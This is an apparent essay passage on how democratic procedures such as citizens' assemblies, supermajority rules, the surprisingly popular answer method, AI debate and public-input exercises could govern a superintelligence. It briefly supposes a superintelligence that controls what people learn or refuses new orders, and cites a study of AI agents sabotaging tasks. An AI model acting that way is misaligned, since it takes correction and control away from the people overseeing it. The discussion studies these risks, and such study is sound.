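Democracies could have a better record than autocracies without making better decisions. Suppose both make ruinous mistakes equally often, and each mistake does one unit of harm a year until a new government reverses it. If voters replace the government after 4 years and a dictator stays for 20, the dictator's mistakes do five times as much harm. If nobody can reverse a mistake, it does the same harm under both.

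Correction of this kind could explain much of the historical advantage of democracies. Swiss men rejected votes for women by about two to one in 1959 and accepted them by about two to one in 1971. The successful autocracies in Besley and Kudamatsu's account could also remove bad leaders, although not through the public.

People can correct a bad decision only if they can see that something has gone wrong and can still change it. After a bad decision about a superintelligence, they might be unable to do either. The system could control what they learn or refuse new orders, or the decision could have killed them. Countries have also been able to learn from neighbours that chose differently, but a decision that affected the whole world would leave no neighbour to learn from.

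In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill every adult man in Mytilene, a city that had rebelled, and sent a ship with the order. The next day the citizens regretted it and narrowly voted to reverse the decision. A second ship arrived just in time to stop the massacre, although Athens still executed about a thousand people it blamed for the revolt. The same electorate had made both decisions, and most of the men survived because the first order took time to carry out.

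## Can decision procedures restore the conditions the theorems need?

A lucky delay saved most of the men of Mytilene, but institutions can deliberately build in extra time, better evidence, and rules that make drastic action harder. Some repairs are easy. Median rules, for instance, remove the incentive to exaggerate. Competence and independence are harder to improve together, because the obvious way to inform people is to let them hear experts and talk to each other, which also makes their errors correlated.

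### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who study an issue for days or months, interview experts, discuss it and then vote. Its main purpose is to raise competence. It also gives members more reason to learn, because each vote is more likely to be decisive. If opinion is evenly divided, each member of a 101-person assembly has about a 1 in 13 chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with 1 in 12,500 for each voter in an electorate of 100 million. Choosing members by lot also makes it hard for people who crave power to get a seat.

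Deliberation can change opinions a great deal. Electricity companies in Texas held eight Deliberative Polls between 1996 and 1998, and the average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In survey experiments on 13 citizens' panels, with more than 10,000 respondents, the panels also raised voters' knowledge of the policies in question, though slightly less among ethnic minorities and some income groups. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compared 22 such bodies and found that members reasoned better where they began with group-building activities and then deliberated for a long time.

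People can know more facts and still choose wrongly. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* measured participants' knowledge with 13 factual questions, asked at four points in the process. Someone could answer all 13 correctly and still strike the wrong balance between lives saved and unnecessary treatment. Most assemblies deal with trade-offs like this, so nobody can check whether their members became more likely to be right.

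A country can combine a small, informed assembly with a mass vote on a divisive subject, as Ireland did with abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens considered the constitution's near-total ban, and 87% of them voted against keeping it in full. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to repeal it. These results don't show that either the assembly or the voters were correct.

The experts who brief an assembly are a common cause of its members' errors. Suppose that without a briefing each member would be right with probability 0.55, independently of the others. The experts are right 90% of the time. When they are, each member is right with probability 0.7, and when they are wrong, with probability 0.4. The briefing raises average competence from 0.55 to 0.67, but its effect on the majority depends on the size of the assembly:

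| Members | Right without the briefing | Right with the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 67% |
| 101 | 84% | 90% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 90% |

If each person would have only a 0.45 chance of being right without the briefing, then the briefing is worthwhile for an assembly of any size, because an unbriefed assembly of 1,001 would almost always be wrong. The case for briefing people is therefore strongest on subjects where the public is likely to be misled, and superintelligence may well be one.

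Organisers can test how much participants' opinions depend on the experts. In the Finnish experiment described in *Expert hearings in mini-publics*, 35 people heard legal and social experts on the first day and health experts on the second, while another 35 heard them in the opposite order. If the two groups disagree after the first day, their opinions partly reflect which experts they heard first.

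A small assembly is also easier to corrupt, since anyone who wanted to control a superintelligence would need to bribe or threaten only 51 members out of 101. Larger panels that serve briefly would be harder to corrupt, but their members would have less time to learn.

### Private judgements and separate panels

One easy safeguard is to have everyone write down a judgement before discussion begins. This gives the organisers a set of fairly independent opinions and lets them see how much discussion changes those opinions. The experiment by Navajas and his colleagues, in which a few group answers were more accurate than many individual ones, started this way.

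In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) gave AI systems a version of the same procedure. Three small models from different companies each guessed how many disks were in a jar, discussed the question in a chat room until they agreed, and then guessed again privately. On a logarithmic scale, the squared error was 0.195 for the average of a group's three first guesses and 0.164 for its agreed answer. Letting the models see one another's numbers without discussion also helped, but less. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

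The procedure also helped these weak models recognise sabotage by an AI agent, which is closer to the problem a superintelligence would pose. But they judged only 25 sabotaged transcripts.

Discussion makes people in the same group shift their opinions together. Goyal and colleagues found that the support people voice for a proposal strongly predicts how their group's opinion shifts afterwards, more so when speakers justify their statements well. Whether the argument was new to the group made no difference. Well-justified statements can still be wrong, so it helps to keep groups separate and give each its own advisers.

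Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time and a panel always follows its adviser. If eleven panels share one adviser, their majority is also right 80% of the time, but if each has its own adviser and the advisers' errors are independent, the majority is right 98.8% of the time. Eleven AI models would be a poor substitute for independent human advisers, because at the error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, they would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

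If panels are kept separate, someone who spots a fatal flaw in a plan can warn only one of them. A second round in which panels exchange their reasons would spread the warning, but also any persuasive mistake. Nobody has tried the full arrangement, with different advisers for each panel, on a scale close to national.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Everyone answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

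One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a big, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect many others to get it wrong, while people who don't know it have no reason to expect much disagreement.

Suppose 90% of people would say that Philadelphia is the capital if it were, and 65% would say so if it were not. Suppose also that everyone knows these figures and considers the two cases equally likely before consulting their own memory.

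1. Someone whose memory suggests yes gives Philadelphia a 58% chance of being the capital, since 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.65) ≈ 0.58. This person predicts that about 80% will say yes (0.58 × 90% + 0.42 × 65%).
2. Someone whose memory suggests no gives it a 22% chance, since 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.35) ≈ 0.22, and by the same calculation predicts about 71%.
3. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 65% say yes and 35% say no. The average prediction for yes is 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 71%, or about 76%.
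4. Yes got 65% when people expected 76%, and no got 35% when they expected 24%. The surprisingly popular answer is no, which is correct.

This works because every prediction is a weighted average of 65% and 90%. The average prediction therefore lies between the two, while the actual vote is either 65% or 90%, so the true answer gets more votes than predicted.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

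For an electorate, the method could correct for voters who are right less than half the time and for errors that come from a shared misleading source, as long as some people recognize that the source is misleading and know that others don't. It doesn't help when everyone is fooled. It can also favor a fringe belief that is slightly more common than people think. If 4% of people believe a conspiracy theory and everyone expects 2%, the theory counts as surprisingly popular.

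The method also creates a new reason to be insincere. In the Philadelphia example, 65 people in every 100 vote yes. If 15 of them want yes to win whatever the truth is, they can predict that nobody else will vote yes. The average prediction then falls from 76% to about 64%, which is below the actual 65%, so yes wins. Quiz organisers can pay people for accurate predictions, but no plausible payment would matter to someone trying to win control of a superintelligence. The published tests used questions whose answers the researchers could look up, and nobody had anything to gain from a wrong answer.

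### Requiring two thirds

A supermajority rule, which requires more than half the votes to approve a change, is meant to prevent drastic mistakes. Suppose 99 independent voters decide whether a superintelligence should carry out a plan, and each is equally good at recognising a safe plan and a dangerous one. Under simple majority rule, the two kinds of error are equally likely. If approval requires 66 votes, they are very different:

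| Competence | Either error, simple majority | Dangerous plan approved, two-thirds rule | Good plan rejected, two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 16% | 0.001% | 99% |
| 0.60 | 2% | Less than 0.00001% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 0.002% | Practically 0% | 20% |
| 0.80 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 0.06% |

When voters have a competence of 0.6, the two-thirds rule prevents nearly all dangerous approvals but also blocks nine out of ten good plans. Adding voters blocks even more good plans, because in a large electorate a good plan gets about 60% of the votes and so almost never reaches two thirds. Unless competence exceeds two thirds, a large electorate under this rule approves almost nothing.

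If good and dangerous plans are equally common and competence is 0.6, the two-thirds rule is better only if approving a dangerous plan would be more than about 40 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That could easily be true of a plan to redesign human biology, but not of the only plan that could stop a pandemic.

Supermajorities can do more good when voters rely on the same evidence. In the first vaccine electorate, a simple majority of a huge group approves 20% of dangerous plans, because the safety trial misleads that often and then persuades 60% of voters. A two-thirds rule stops all of these plans. It also blocks no additional good plans here, since those with a sound trial get 70% of the vote and still pass, while those with a misleading trial would have failed under a simple majority too. But the margin is narrow, and the rule would give no protection if a misleading trial persuaded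 70% of voters.

Similarly, a two-thirds rule would block the malevolent faction described earlier, in which 60% of members want others to suffer. A supermajority rule can also limit an agenda setter. When three groups divided a fortune, each proposal in the cycle won with exactly two thirds of the votes, so a slightly higher threshold would have blocked them all. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1988 that under a 64% rule, the average voter's ideal policy can't lose to any alternative, however many dimensions policy has. They assumed that voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal and that these ideals are concentrated in the middle, not at opposite extremes.

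Unlike most of these procedures, supermajority rules have long been used in large electorates. An assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia spent most of 2004 studying voting systems and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. In the referendum that followed, 57.7% of voters agreed, but the threshold was 60%, so the old system stayed.

### Judging debates between AI systems

Voters who direct a superintelligence would have to assess advice from a system that knows far more than they do. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers. Proponents hope that each system will expose the other's mistakes clearly enough for a less knowledgeable judge to choose correctly.

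*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this on 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general subject. In a comparison condition, a single AI consultant argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong. The table shows how often people, or groups for the two kinds of vote, were right:

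| Procedure | Before | After the AI's arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant, judged alone | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

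The gains were statistically significant only for people who judged debates alone and for the two kinds of vote. A single adviser didn't help at all, which is a reason not to let voters simply ask one system what to do.

Most of the improvement came from the debate and very little from pooling judgements. Across the debate and discussion conditions, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so a simple majority vote added about one percentage point. Weighting votes by confidence did better because confidence partly tracked accuracy. Judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgements were that confident.

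Talking afterwards didn't help people, and it could make AI judges less accurate. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of copies that didn't have to agree, a lone judge abandoned a right answer 26% of the time but a wrong answer only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones. These results are a reason to let judges vote separately and never force them to agree.

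Debate therefore seems to correct some of people's incompetence, but it may make their judgments less independent, since everyone who reads the same debate can fall for the same clever argument. The experiment couldn't measure that risk for an electorate, because its discussion groups had only two to four people and a coordinator. Its questions also had known answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 is far from a superintelligence. A much more capable system might be better at making a false answer convincing than its opponent is at explaining why the answer is false.

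### Public input to AI models

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants voted on rules or added their own through Polis, an online platform. DailyAI reports that they cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The resulting public constitution used the statements with broad agreement.

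The result was 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's existing set, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half of the content overlapped. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the team trained a model on each set and compared them. The two performed similarly, and Tech Newsday's *Anthropic seeks public help to govern AI models* (2023) reported that the model trained on the public's principles was less biased across nine social categories. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents this as the beginning of a more democratic way to align AI.

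Voting separately on short statements keeps people's errors fairly independent, and keeping only widely accepted statements works like a supermajority rule. But participants had no long briefing, so the process did little to improve their competence. Anthropic also kept the final decision. It edited the statements slightly for a research model, and Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released.

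*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used a different method. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

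Ovadya and colleagues provide a scale for judging how much power such exercises transfer:

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the existing authority decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the authority |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a predetermined process |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically under agreed conditions |
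| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes |

They place Anthropic's experiment at level 1, and OpenAI's belongs there too. Collective control of a superintelligence would need at least level 3. Some existing arrangements are binding, such as Meta's Oversight Board, which decides whether individual posts stay up. They rate this as level 4, but the board wasn't designed to represent the public. They also warn that binding an organisation to the decisions of a badly designed process can be dangerous, and that the organisation must be technically and legally able to bind itself. If a developer promises to obey an assembly but keeps the passwords, it can still override the assembly's decisions.

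More recent exercises have involved more people but given them no more power. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 Deliberative Poll on AI agents involving 503 people from the United States and India and six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks but more willing if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the exercise public consultation. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* recounts how 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

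California opened its consultation on AI to every resident in May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that the strongest support was for holding companies accountable for harm, limiting the damage from AI's use of resources, and setting rules for safe use. The state will use the results to guide policy, but an open invitation attracts people who already care about the subject, so it loses one of the main advantages of choosing participants by lottery. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which an AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries, has the same weakness.

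Anthropic still sets Claude's rules itself. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents them as the company's vision of the model's values and behaviour. Anthropic reports in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) that it has since held discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

Some new proposals go further. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a country write a constitution for its own AI models and keep revising it. Where informed people still disagree about values, the constitution would include both the majority's and the minority's versions, with equal standing. Including both is more honest than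 declaring a winner, but a yes-or-no decision about an irreversible plan can't follow both.

Beltoft and colleagues also simulated sabotage. Their constitution stayed stable even when half of all citizens had bad intentions, if well-meaning people held 75% of the seats in the deliberating body. A lottery would rarely produce such a body. If half the population has bad intentions, a random committee of 20 has at least 15 well-meaning members about 2% of the time, and a committee of 100 has at least 75 about once in 3.5 million draws. Someone would have to screen the members, which would give the screener much of the power.

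*Habermolt* (2026) is the most direct attempt to scale deliberation to a whole population. It is a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for people who don't have time to do so themselves. Each agent learns its user's views through an interview, and users can inspect and correct what it produces. Millions of people could take part this way, but if all their agents ran on the same model, they could all make the same mistake.
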